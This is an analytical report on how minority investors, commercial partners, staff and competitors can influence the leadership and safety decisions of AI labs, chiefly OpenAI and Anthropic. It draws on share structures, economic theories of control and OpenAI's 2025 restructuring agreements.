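# How minority investors and commercial partners influence the leadership of AI labs

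## Who owns, funds and governs an AI lab

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have both raised very large sums from investment funds and from technology companies that also sell them chips and data-centre capacity. None of these backers holds enough votes to win a shareholder vote alone. This report examines how a party without a majority of votes can affect who runs a lab and, through that person, what the lab does.

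Minority investors and commercial partners can influence a lab's leadership partly because company law lets the lab grant votes, vetoes and profits separately. The rest of their influence comes from supplying what the lab needs to keep operating. A backer with no vote may still decide whether to send the next instalment of money, or which labs to sell next year's chips to.

### What shareholders, directors and chief executives decide

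Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware corporations. Under Delaware law, shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter, the company's founding document. The board approves the biggest commitments and hires and dismisses the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day. To dismiss a chief executive, even a majority of shareholders must therefore ordinarily persuade the directors or replace them.

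Chief executives control much of the safety policy at AI labs. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses the risks of each new model, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, or a designated alternative decides whether it is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*. A safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release. Anthropic's arrangements are less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions. An outsider who can influence the choice of chief executive can therefore indirectly influence what a lab releases, but only to the extent that the board does not intervene.

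Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit. In an ordinary Delaware company, the beneficiaries are the company and its shareholders. Both labs are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives the company's public purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The balancing requirement gives directors a lot of discretion, since they could cite the public purpose when they turn down a backer's demand or the shareholders' interests when they grant it.

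### Why a share of the profits is not a share of the votes

An ordinary share carries a claim on profits and one vote. A company can separate voting power from the claim on profits, for example by issuing supervoting shares, which carry more votes each. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares and each of those 10 carries ten votes, the founder has 100 votes and everyone else has 90 combined.

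Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 with a share structure that limits outside investors' votes. Its seven co-founders own a company that holds one special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no claim on profits. The public therefore cannot hold more than 49.9% of those votes, however many shares it buys, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The co-founders' own holdings listed in the article add up to about 1.7 billion shares. Amazon holds 1.92 billion, but its shares carry no votes. Neither the co-founders nor the investors elect most of the board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, elects four of the seven directors.

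OpenAI reached a similar separation through a nonprofit parent, an organisation without owners that controls a commercial company. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's commercial company but appoints and removes all of the company's directors. The foundation still has a financial interest in the share price, since its equity and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

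A larger stake in an AI lab does not always bring more power to choose its directors. Amazon has a larger stake in Anthropic than the founders do, and Microsoft's reported 27% stake in OpenAI is larger than the OpenAI Foundation's, but the founders and the Foundation have more say in choosing directors.

Investors who cannot appoint directors may negotiate for lesser rights, such as consent rights or a board observer seat. A consent right lets its holder veto listed decisions, such as selling the company or issuing new shares. The holder cannot use it to initiate decisions, but a chief executive who needs the holder's approval has a reason to keep them content. A board observer attends board meetings without a vote. Paul Christiano, for instance, whom the OpenAI Foundation added to its board in September 2026, observes the commercial company's board in this way. An observer seat lets an investor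 learn of plans early and object before the directors have made up their minds.

Staff also have a financial interest, because labs pay them partly in shares. At a private company, staff can often turn their shares into cash only through a tender offer, which is an organised purchase of existing shares. The money has to come from outside, so thousands of employees can miss a payout if a buyer withdraws. Staff depend less on such buyers after a listing, since they can then sell their shares on the exchange, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* pointed out. As of December 2026, OpenAI is still private.

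### Why labs depend on a few very large backers

Training and running the largest models takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house and power them. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026 and said that it needed "compute, distribution, and capital" (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Amazon promised up to $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank promised $30 billion each. Amazon and Nvidia are also OpenAI's suppliers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly with the* (2026) noted that $35 billion of Amazon's share depended on conditions that OpenAI did not specify.

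By the time of its listing, Anthropic had committed to nearly $900 billion of computing spending, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion in the years before the listing. The commitments equal more than six times that sum, or about eleven years of revenue at the annual rate Anthropic reported for October. The company can meet them only if sales keep growing fast or investors keep adding money.

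Few firms can invest sums this large, and many of those that can sell compute. In July 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and struck a chip deal with it, The Information reported. When Anthropic listed, it also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies. Google's parent Alphabet led that sale, and Nvidia and AMD took part, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Some of the money that suppliers invest in a lab returns to them as payment for chips and cloud services.

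Amazon and Google each own shares in Anthropic, rent it computing capacity, sell its models to their own cloud customers, and build rival models (Nova at Amazon and Gemini at Google). Reuters saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. According to its report, published in Business Standard as *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), customers who bought through the two companies' clouds brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. The two companies kept roughly 16 cents of each dollar. At the end of 2025, they were also responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed.

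Anthropic warned in the same draft that this reliance could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to compute. It said the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms and might take them into account when they allocate capacity. Lawyers write such warnings to cover whatever might happen, so this one is not evidence that Amazon or Google has ever done this. Anthropic also presented the relationships as an advantage because they give it access to sales networks it could not build alone. The cloud companies depend on Anthropic too, since a supplier that has built data centres for one customer needs that customer to stay solvent.

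The technology commentator M.G. Siegler is more suspicious. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) describes these stakes as hedges on the big companies' own AI work, and supposes that they stop short of control only because control would raise red flags. The claim about red flags is a guess about motive, but the pattern of holdings fits the hedging claim fairly well. Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft have all put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic; *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) lists Microsoft among Anthropic's backers. Google owns shares in Anthropic and in SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the lab xAI. A firm that backs two rivals does not obviously gain when one beats the other, so investors do not necessarily want their labs to race.

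### Six labs compared

Sources differ on some of the percentages in the table below. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) gives 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google, based on a filing Anthropic made before it enlarged the share sale. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) gives close to 11% and nearly 10%. These lower figures are "fully diluted", meaning they also count shares that would be created if holders of options and convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) used their rights.

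SoftBank reported a stake of about 13% in OpenAI in its November results, according to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). Microsoft's 27% has weaker support. It comes from *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026), an article on a general technology site, and may well predate the February investment. That investment added $110 billion to a company valued at $730 billion, so the new shares would make up about 13% of the total once all the money arrived. If Microsoft bought none of them, its stake would fall from 27% to between 23% and 24%.

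| Lab | Largest outside holders, or parent | Who elects the board | Main compute suppliers | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, about 27% (perhaps less since February); SoftBank, about 13%; Nvidia and Amazon also hold shares | OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% | Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave; chips from Nvidia | August to November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Amazon, 14.7%; Google, 13.7%; neither has votes. Other holders below 5%: mostly undisclosed in the prospectus | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' votes decide the other three | Amazon, Google and Microsoft | November 2026 |
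| xAI | SpaceX (parent), in which Google held shares worth $94.1 billion | SpaceX's shareholders; Elon Musk has most of the votes | SpaceX's own data centres; chips from Nvidia | July 2026 |
| Mistral (France) | ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, about 11% | Shareholders, on terms set in the company's articles | Its own and rented data centres; chips from Nvidia | September 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet (parent) | Alphabet's shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin have most of the votes | Google's own data centres and chips | 2025 |
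| Meta | Fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock | Meta's shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes | Its own data centres; chips from Nvidia and AMD | 2025 |

At xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, founders with most of the votes control the parent company, which pays for the compute largely from its own business or fundraising. An outside investor who disliked the lab's leadership would have to persuade Musk, Page and Brin, or Zuckerberg to change it. Outside backers matter most at OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, which have no rich parent company to fund them. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.

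### Four sources of pressure

When a lab changes its leader or its plans under pressure, that pressure may come from investors, commercial partners, staff who own shares, or competitors. Each group can offer or withhold different things.

An investor can put pressure on a lab's leadership by refusing to join the next funding round, withholding an instalment, using a veto, or suing. The strength of that pressure depends on timing, because a lab with plenty of cash can go against its shareholders' wishes for a while.

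Commercial partners can influence a lab's leadership without owning shares. A cloud company can deliver capacity late, charge more at the next renewal, or steer customers towards another lab's model, and a large customer can take its business elsewhere. How much pressure they can apply depends on the contract and the lab's alternatives, which is one reason for Anthropic to buy from several suppliers.

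Staff can leave, and a lab that loses its researchers loses much of what its investors paid for. Staff motives are mixed, since an employee may believe in the chief executive and also have a fortune in unsold shares. Some staff also have formal power. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing Anthropic's founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Trust. The influence of staff can be hard to separate from that of investors. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back four days later after what Stokel-Walker calls an employee revolt and "huge pressure from investors." Both groups wanted him back, so the outcome alone doesn't show which of them moved the board.

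Competitors have no board seat, contract or vote at a lab, but they may put more pressure on its leaders than investors or partners do. They hire away researchers and release products that its leaders feel they must match. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. A chief executive who believed that would hurry even if shareholders were patient. So if a lab cuts a safety test short after taking an investor's money, that shows little about the investor's influence unless other evidence rules out competition as the cause, such as a rival's launch the month before.

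The same company can also appear under several of these headings, and its interests under each may conflict. Suppose Amazon considered giving Anthropic less capacity and using the chips for its own models. Because it owns somewhere between 11% and 15% of Anthropic's shares, it would lose 11 to 15 cents for every dollar of value Anthropic lost, but it would keep every dollar its own business gained.

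## What economic theory predicts about investors without a majority

Amazon could move chips from Anthropic to its own models only if its contracts left it free to do so, and no contract covers every case. The people who sign a five-year supply deal cannot know which chips will be best in the third year, or whether a new model will be too dangerous to release. Economists call such contracts incomplete, and much of their work on power in companies is about who decides in the cases a contract doesn't cover.

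### Who decides when the contract runs out

In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2016) recalls that he and Sanford Grossman began in 1983 by asking why one firm would ever buy another instead of signing a contract with it. Their answer, published in 1986, was that the owner of an asset holds the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Hart and John Moore developed the argument in 1990. In their version, power comes from being able to deny others the use of an asset they need.

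Suppose a lab could invent a training method worth 10, but would need a cloud company to rearrange a data centre before using it. Their contract does not mention the method, so if the cloud company owns the data centre, it can refuse. The two must then bargain, and an even split leaves the lab with 5. A lab that expects this will spend no more than 5 on inventing the method. If the lab owned the data centre, it would not need to bargain and could keep all 10. The cloud company's bargaining power comes from owning the data centre, and it would have that power even if it owned none of the lab's shares.

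According to an article on VoxEU, an economics site, Hart largely abandoned residual control rights in his later work because of an argument by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. They showed that people who cannot describe future events may still be able to agree on a procedure that fills the gaps in their contract, provided they can work out what the possible outcomes would be worth to them. This is a serious problem for the theory's foundations, but it matters less for predicting what happens at a lab, where the parties do sign contracts with gaps and then argue about them.

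### When control should pass to the investor

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton applied the idea to finance in 1992. In their model, an investor cares only about money, while a founder without money of his own also gets "private benefits" from the project, such as satisfaction or reputation. Hart's *Financial Contracting* (2001) gives a numerical example. The founder receives 10% of the cash and values carrying on with the project at $100. If stopping would save $200, the two of them together would be better off stopping, but a founder in control would carry on because his share of the saving is only $20. If stopping would save only $80, they would be better off carrying on, but an investor in control would stop.

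Aghion and Bolton concluded that control should depend on events, since neither party always chooses well. The investor should have control when pursuing only cash would do the two of them little harm, and the founder should have it otherwise, as long as the investor can still expect to recover the investment.

Hart points out that the model doesn't require control to pass to investors when results are bad, although people often summarise it that way and venture-capital contracts tend to follow that pattern. A start-up might succeed so well that it outgrows its founder, in which case the investor should take over in good times. He suggests that contracts avoid this because a founder who expects to lose his job if the company succeeds has little reason to work for that success. In a model by Yerramilli (2011), either the investor always has control or the manager keeps it only after good interim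 performance, so the link to bad results does follow. A published comment on *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting* (1992) showed that the paper's main result on contingent control needs an additional condition.

In this model, a chief executive's commitment to safety would count as a private benefit if the investor did not share it. Whoever had control would then decide whether the lab spent six months testing an AI system or sold it immediately. A chief executive's wish to be first to build a historic technology would also count as a private benefit, and in that case the investor might be the more cautious of the two. The model includes only the founder's and investor's gains, not harm to the public, so a contract that is efficient for them could still be dangerous for everyone else.

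An investor can undo a bad allocation of control more easily than a founder with no money can. In the example where stopping saves $200, the investor could pay a founder in control to stop, and any sum between $80 and $180 would leave both better off. A founder with no money could not buy a concession from an investor in control. This difference is smaller at a lab whose founders own billions of dollars of shares, if they can sell or borrow against them.

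### Why paying in instalments gives an investor power

Under staged funding, an investor promises money in parts and releases each part only when a condition is met. An investor who pays $100 million in four equal instalments can still withhold $75 million after the first payment, while one who pays it all on the first day has nothing left to withhold. By the time a later instalment is due, the lab has spent the earlier money and may be unable to finish without the rest. The parties can therefore renegotiate at each instalment. The lab may offer a new board seat or a faster product launch to keep the money coming, particularly if it has missed a target and needs the investor to waive a condition.

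An investor can close a project by refusing to pay the next instalment, as surely as a vote could. But refusing also puts the investor's earlier instalments at risk, and the threat is weak if another investor would gladly take its place. The investor's discretion also depends on how precisely the parties wrote the condition for payment. If an instalment falls due when revenue reaches a stated figure, the investor has little discretion once the lab reaches it, but a condition such as "satisfactory progress" leaves the investor a good deal of discretion.

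Venture capitalists usually have less control in late funding rounds. Hart's explanation is that a nearly finished project needs little cash compared with its future profits. An AI lab may not follow this pattern, because it needs more compute as it grows. If its spending commitments rise faster than its revenue, the theory does not predict that its backers' power will decline over time.

### Hold-up and dependence

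Hold-up means using a partner's dependence to extract better terms after the partner has committed. Economists knew of this problem before Grossman and Hart. In a lecture quoted in *Zingales on Hart* (2018), the economist Luigi Zingales names Oliver Williamson, Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian among the main contributors in the 1970s to the study of when firms should make things themselves or buy them.

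Before signing a contract, a lab can choose among several chip suppliers. Suppose it then rewrites its training software for one supplier's chips, and moving to another would cost $3 billion. At the next renewal, the supplier can charge almost $3 billion more than its rivals would, and the lab would still be better off staying. The supplier could also ask for something other than money, such as exclusive rights to sell a model. Economists call this hold-up, and the lab can do it to the supplier if the supplier has built a data centre that no other customer wants. Long contracts and second suppliers protect against hold-up, and a supplier's shareholding in the lab can too.

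Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, who studied organisations rather than contracts, argued more broadly in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that organisations adapt to whoever controls what they need to survive. Under their theory, called resource dependence, an outsider has more power when the resource is more important, the outsider has more discretion over it, and there are fewer alternatives. The outsider can have this influence without renegotiating anything or making a threat. For example, a board that depends on one cloud company may pass over a candidate for chief executive whom that company dislikes, even if the company never mentions the matter.

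Sam Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*'s survey of AI law. If Pfeffer and Salancik are right, Microsoft should have lost influence over OpenAI as the lab added other suppliers, even if Microsoft's shareholding had stayed the same.

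### Complaining and leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is going wrong. Its members or customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Either can strengthen the other. For example, managers may listen more carefully to someone who could leave. But if the people who care most leave first, fewer stay to push for change.

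The threat that a large shareholder will sell may influence managers. Admati and Pfleiderer (2009), in *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism*, modelled such a shareholder, who knows something about the managers' conduct that other investors do not. If the shareholder sells, others infer bad news and the share price falls, which hurts managers whose pay depends on it. Managers who foresee this may behave better. In the model, the threat often works, but it does not necessarily work better when the shareholder has more private information. The threat's effects also differ considerably depending on whether the shareholder wants managers to do something or to stop doing something.

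Many large shareholders manage other people's money. *The Wall Street Walk when Blockholders Compete for Flows*, by Dasgupta and Piacentino, found that the threat to sell shares loses credibility when such managers compete for clients' capital. Managers with more of their own money at stake can use the threat more successfully. A shareholder who can trade on what it knows also does not always want what is good for the company. *Weak Governance by Informed Active Shareholders*, by Goldman and Wang (2021), models takeovers and shows that the chance to trade later can lead such a shareholder to support a purchase that destroys value, so giving it more influence can worsen the company's governance.

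Much of the contact between investors and executives happens in private. Levit (2018), in *Soft Shareholder Activism*, studied investors who cannot impose their ideas and have to persuade the board or other shareholders. In Levit's model, the threat of a public campaign makes these conversations more productive. The option to sell shares helps only if the investor's proposal is riskier than the status quo or if a campaign would be ineffective. At Anthropic, the founders' company has a majority of the votes on general matters, so outside shareholders could hardly win a campaign that the founders opposed. Levit's result therefore suggests that their freedom to sell could make private talks more productive.

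OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so an unhappy investor cannot push down a daily price by selling. The nearest equivalent is to decline the next funding round. A commercial partner can exit more drastically, because it can withdraw compute as well as money.

### Would a partner really leave?

A partner's threat to leave influences a lab's directors only if they believe the partner would carry it out. In an illustrative case, a lab is worth 100 if its cloud partner stays, and 20 if the partner withdraws its compute and hires the lab's staff. A partner with 30% of the shares has a stake worth 30 if it stays and 6 if it leaves, but by leaving it also gains whatever the staff are worth to it.

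| Partner's stake | Value of the staff to the partner | Partner has by staying | Partner has by leaving | Credible threat? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 40 | 30 | 6 + 40 = 46 | Yes |
| 30% | 10 | 30 | 6 + 10 = 16 | No |
| 5% | 10 | 5 | 1 + 10 = 11 | Yes |

A smaller stake can make a partner's threat to leave more credible. Leaving destroys 80 of the lab's value, and the partner bears that loss in proportion to its stake. A partner with a 30% stake loses 24, so it gains by leaving only if the staff are worth more than 24 to it. A partner with a 5% stake loses 4, so it would leave for staff worth 5.

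When the threat to leave is credible, the partner may never need to carry it out. With a 30% stake and staff worth 40, it needs a concession worth at least 16 to stay. The other shareholders' shares are worth 70 if the partner stays and 14 if it leaves, so they would give up as much as 56 to keep it. They might sell it cheaper shares or, if the partner cares who runs the lab, replace the chief executive. Outsiders would see the lab make a decision its partner liked, but might not see the threat.

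The example leaves out several losses the partner could face by leaving. It would lose what the lab pays for compute, though it would recover most of that quickly if other customers are waiting for the chips. It may owe damages for breaking its contract, and other labs may hesitate to depend on a supplier that has just dismantled a customer. But a threat the partner would not carry out can still succeed as a bluff, because the lab's directors do not know exactly what the staff are worth to the partner. In the second row, they would give way if they believed the figure was 30 when it was really 10.

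### Amoral drift

These theories all concern a backer who wants something and has a way to get it. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) describes "amoral drift", in which a company might give up its social aims even though most of its shareholders want to keep them.

In their example, a company can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution. A shareholder who counts each dollar of pollution as a loss of more than about 83 cents would vote for the clean option. A bidder who cares only about money then offers $120 for the whole company and announces that shareholders who refuse will receive only $110 if the bid succeeds. Each small shareholder knows that her decision will almost certainly not settle the outcome, so she does not feel responsible for it and takes the higher price. The bidder wins, pollutes, and makes $30. Nobody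 bids to make a polluting company clean, because that would mean paying $150 for a company and then earning $100 from it. Directors who want to keep their jobs may choose the dirty option before any bidder arrives.

Hart and Zingales add that American law has since made this kind of bid very difficult. They consider activist investors, who buy a small stake and campaign to change a company's leadership or strategy, less dangerous than bidders, because an activist needs votes from other shareholders, and those who prefer the clean option can withhold theirs. Some drift may remain because directors and fund managers believe, wrongly in the economists' view, that the law obliges them to maximise the share price.

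The original mechanism hardly fits OpenAI or Anthropic, since a hostile bidder could not win control of either by buying up shares. Both labs use protections that Hart and Zingales discuss, including unequal voting rights, a foundation with a large holding, and a stated public purpose. The economists had doubts about some of these, because courts rarely overrule directors for neglecting a mission statement, and a board that nobody can remove may protect incompetent managers as well as the mission.

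*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* credits the law professor Roberto Tallarita with first applying the idea of drift to AI companies, in 2023. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people by limiting the power of ordinary shareholders while giving shares to staff and technology suppliers, who can cripple a lab by leaving. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". An employee on a salary or a supplier owed a fixed sum normally prefers a stable company, but one who owns shares gains if a risky strategy pays off. The chapter gives OpenAI's 2023 leadership crisis as a possible example but says its account is speculative.

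This has more in common with hold-up than with the takeover story, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The chapter also treats a supplier as more dangerous when it holds equity, whereas in the worked example a larger stake made the supplier's threat less credible. Both can be true, because a larger stake gives the supplier more reason to want profit from the lab and less reason to wreck it. Whether the lab faces more pressure depends on which effect is larger, and the chapter does not measure either.

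It suggests giving staff more shares if the lab meets safety goals. But safety is hard to measure, and a three-year share award would do little about a danger that appears after ten years. It also considers bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals. These would let a lab pay staff and suppliers in cash, but finding enough buyers would be difficult.

### Do investors want less safety?

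The prediction of drift depends on investors wanting profit more than safety, and some may not. Hart and Zingales, in *The New Corporate Governance*, describe shareholders who press companies on environmental and social issues, sometimes seeking actions that may reduce market value. An investor in a lab might likewise accept a lower return in exchange for more careful testing.

Even an investor who cares only about money may bear some of the cost of an accident. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, such as Amazon, would lose on both investments if a disaster at one lab led governments to restrict both. A fund that owns shares across the whole stock market would lose money from any accident large enough to damage the economy. But shareholders can lose no more than they invested in a lab, however much harm it does to others. If a release would probably make an investor $10 billion but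 carried a small chance of $500 billion in damage to the public, most of that damage would fall on other people. Investors therefore have a financial reason to want some safety, though probably less than the public would want.

Reducing investors' power might not make a lab safer either. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) reports on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who compare the two labs with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever owned the company, but self-appointed guardians could put its social mission ahead of profit. According to the abstract on LexBlog, the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. One ice-cream company is weak evidence about AI labs, but the case shows that people protected from investors can still make bad decisions about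 a mission.

Competition can also produce what looks like drift. Hart and Zingales consider a company whose only rival has already chosen a cheaper, dirty technology. If the company stays clean, it may lose the whole market to the rival, which may then do more damage than the company would have done. Even shareholders who want less damage might therefore vote for the dirty technology. A lab's safety-minded investors and its chief executive could agree to hurry for the same reason, without either pressing the other.

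### What would count as evidence

Influence is hard to detect because an effective threat often leaves no public evidence. The timing of decisions helps reveal it, as do comparisons between labs that depend on outsiders to different degrees.

| Theory | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete contracts | When a dispute falls outside the contract, the party with the veto or the needed asset gets better terms | Such parties do no better than backers without those rights |
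| Control that depends on events (Aghion and Bolton) | Investors gain control where the founder's aims have become costly compared with their value to the founder | Control moves without regard to that conflict |
| Staged funding | Labs make concessions shortly before an instalment or a new round | Labs with plenty of cash concede just as often |
| Hold-up | A supplier demands more once the lab has adapted to its chips | Terms stay the same although switching has become expensive |
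| Resource dependence | A lab defers less to a supplier after finding another, even if nobody made a threat | Its choices stay the same as its dependence falls |
| Voice and exit | Leaders change course after a large holder threatens to sell or campaign | Holders sell or campaign and leaders carry on |
| Amoral drift | Safety commitments weaken as owners or partners gain from profit, although many owners would prefer to keep them | Those same owners and partners support costly safety measures |

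A weakened safety commitment at OpenAI or Anthropic would fit the last theory, but competition would explain it equally well. Meta and Google DeepMind are useful comparisons because they depend much less on outside backers. If they also weakened similar commitments at about the same time, competition would be the more likely cause. If only the labs raising money did so, the case for investor influence would be stronger.

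## What OpenAI's charter and contracts give its investors

OpenAI's investors have never been able to elect its directors. Their power has come from contracts, such as technology licences, exclusive supply deals and conditional promises of money. Both the contracts and the company the investors hold stakes in have changed several times since 2019.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help pay for its research, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Investors in the subsidiary could earn profits only up to a cap, and the nonprofit had a right to everything above it. With a cap of 20 times the investment, for example, someone who put in $1 billion could receive at most $20 billion. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps that applied just before it abolished them. A cap weakens an investor's reason to push for growth, because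 an investor who expects to reach it gains nothing from further profit.

The nonprofit's board controlled both organisations. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers, campaigners and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the restructuring, describes this as management-level control, meaning that the nonprofit could direct the business itself as well as choose who ran it. The nonprofit had this control even though it reportedly owned only about 2% of the equity in 2023. This arrangement left Microsoft, the main investor, "blindsided" when the board dismissed Sam Altman that November, as Sherwood News put it.

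Microsoft's power came from commercial agreements that made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and gave it a licence to use OpenAI's technology. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of work, so Microsoft risked losing access to OpenAI's newest work when it became most valuable. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern."

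### Money that depended on restructuring

According to press reports, investors in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round could reclaim or convert their money if the company did not restructure within two years. SoftBank's 2025 commitment would reportedly shrink without a restructuring. OpenAI has not published these contracts, so their exact terms, including what would have counted as a restructuring, are uncertain.

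A clause of this kind can influence a board that investors cannot elect, because the lab may have to repay them if the board does nothing. Suppose a lab raises $6 billion, and the investors can demand it back if the lab has not lifted its cap on profits within two years. After eighteen months, the lab has spent $5 billion on compute. To keep the cap, the directors must find another $5 billion in six months. Any new investor will know why they need the money and will probably ask for the same change. The directors must then lift the cap or risk insolvency. Even a director who cares only about the mission might vote to lift it, because the lab could not pursue its mission if it were insolvent.

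The lab has only $1 billion left, though, so investors who carried out their threat to demand repayment might recover a sixth of their money and wreck a company worth far more. As a group, they would do better to extend the deadline. But if each investor can demand repayment separately, each has a reason to do so before the cash runs out, as depositors do in a bank run.

A promise to invest less if the lab doesn't meet a condition can be a more credible threat. An investor that has promised $30 billion, but only $20 billion if the lab doesn't restructure, can keep the last $10 billion. It suffers only if the shortfall reduces the value of the shares it already has. The lab may suffer much more if it has signed data-centre contracts on the assumption that all $30 billion would arrive.

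OpenAI proposed a restructuring in December 2024, two months after the funding round. Under the plan, the commercial company would have run itself while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued in April 2025 that ending nonprofit control would violate a duty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries, the public.

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, but that the company would still replace capped profits with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock." OpenAI said the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. Later that month, OpenAI (2025) assured California's attorney general in a letter that it was meeting its legal obligations.

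Investors got shares with no cap on returns but no right to appoint directors. They may have cared mostly about removing the cap, or the attorneys general may have kept them from getting more. The timing fits investors having pushed for the restructuring, but OpenAI had its own reasons to want ordinary shares, which make it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

### The October 2025 agreements

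OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company.

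The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when the public needs caution. The warrant adds to the Foundation's interest in growth, but it would be worthless if an accident ruined the company.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have challenged the restructuring but agreed not to object if a list of conditions was met. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, gives the Foundation "the sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. This power comes from a special class of share, Class N, and lasts as long as the Foundation holds it. The Foundation's 26% stake is separate, so the Foundation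 could sell ordinary shares without losing its power to appoint directors.

OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its stated mission or its governance guidelines;
- sell the company or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create shares that vote on the election of directors, with an exception for certain Class B shares;
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

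Large investors often negotiate consent rights like these for themselves, but at OpenAI the rights protect the Foundation from investors. If Amazon asked for a vote on directors in return for its next $10 billion, Altman could not grant it without the Foundation's approval.

Investors might instead try to persuade the Foundation to give up its special shares. The agreement leaves that decision "in the control of the NFP Board," the Foundation's own directors. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a charter amendment that removes its right to appoint directors. The notice period gives the attorney general time to investigate and go to court, but the agreement does not grant a veto.

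On safety and security issues, the directors must consider only the mission, instead of balancing interests as they otherwise would. The agreement expressly excludes "the pecuniary interests of stockholders." The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems," even if a model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

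If Microsoft wanted to sell a new model before the end of the quarter and the committee wanted three more months of testing, the directors could not lawfully count Microsoft's lost revenue as a reason to release the model. They could count that loss in a dispute over prices or lobbying, because the ordinary balancing rule would apply.

OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security issue, and the California agreement leaves unclear whether dismissing a chief executive could be one. This would matter if directors wanted to dismiss a chief executive for rushing a release and investors threatened to withdraw their money.

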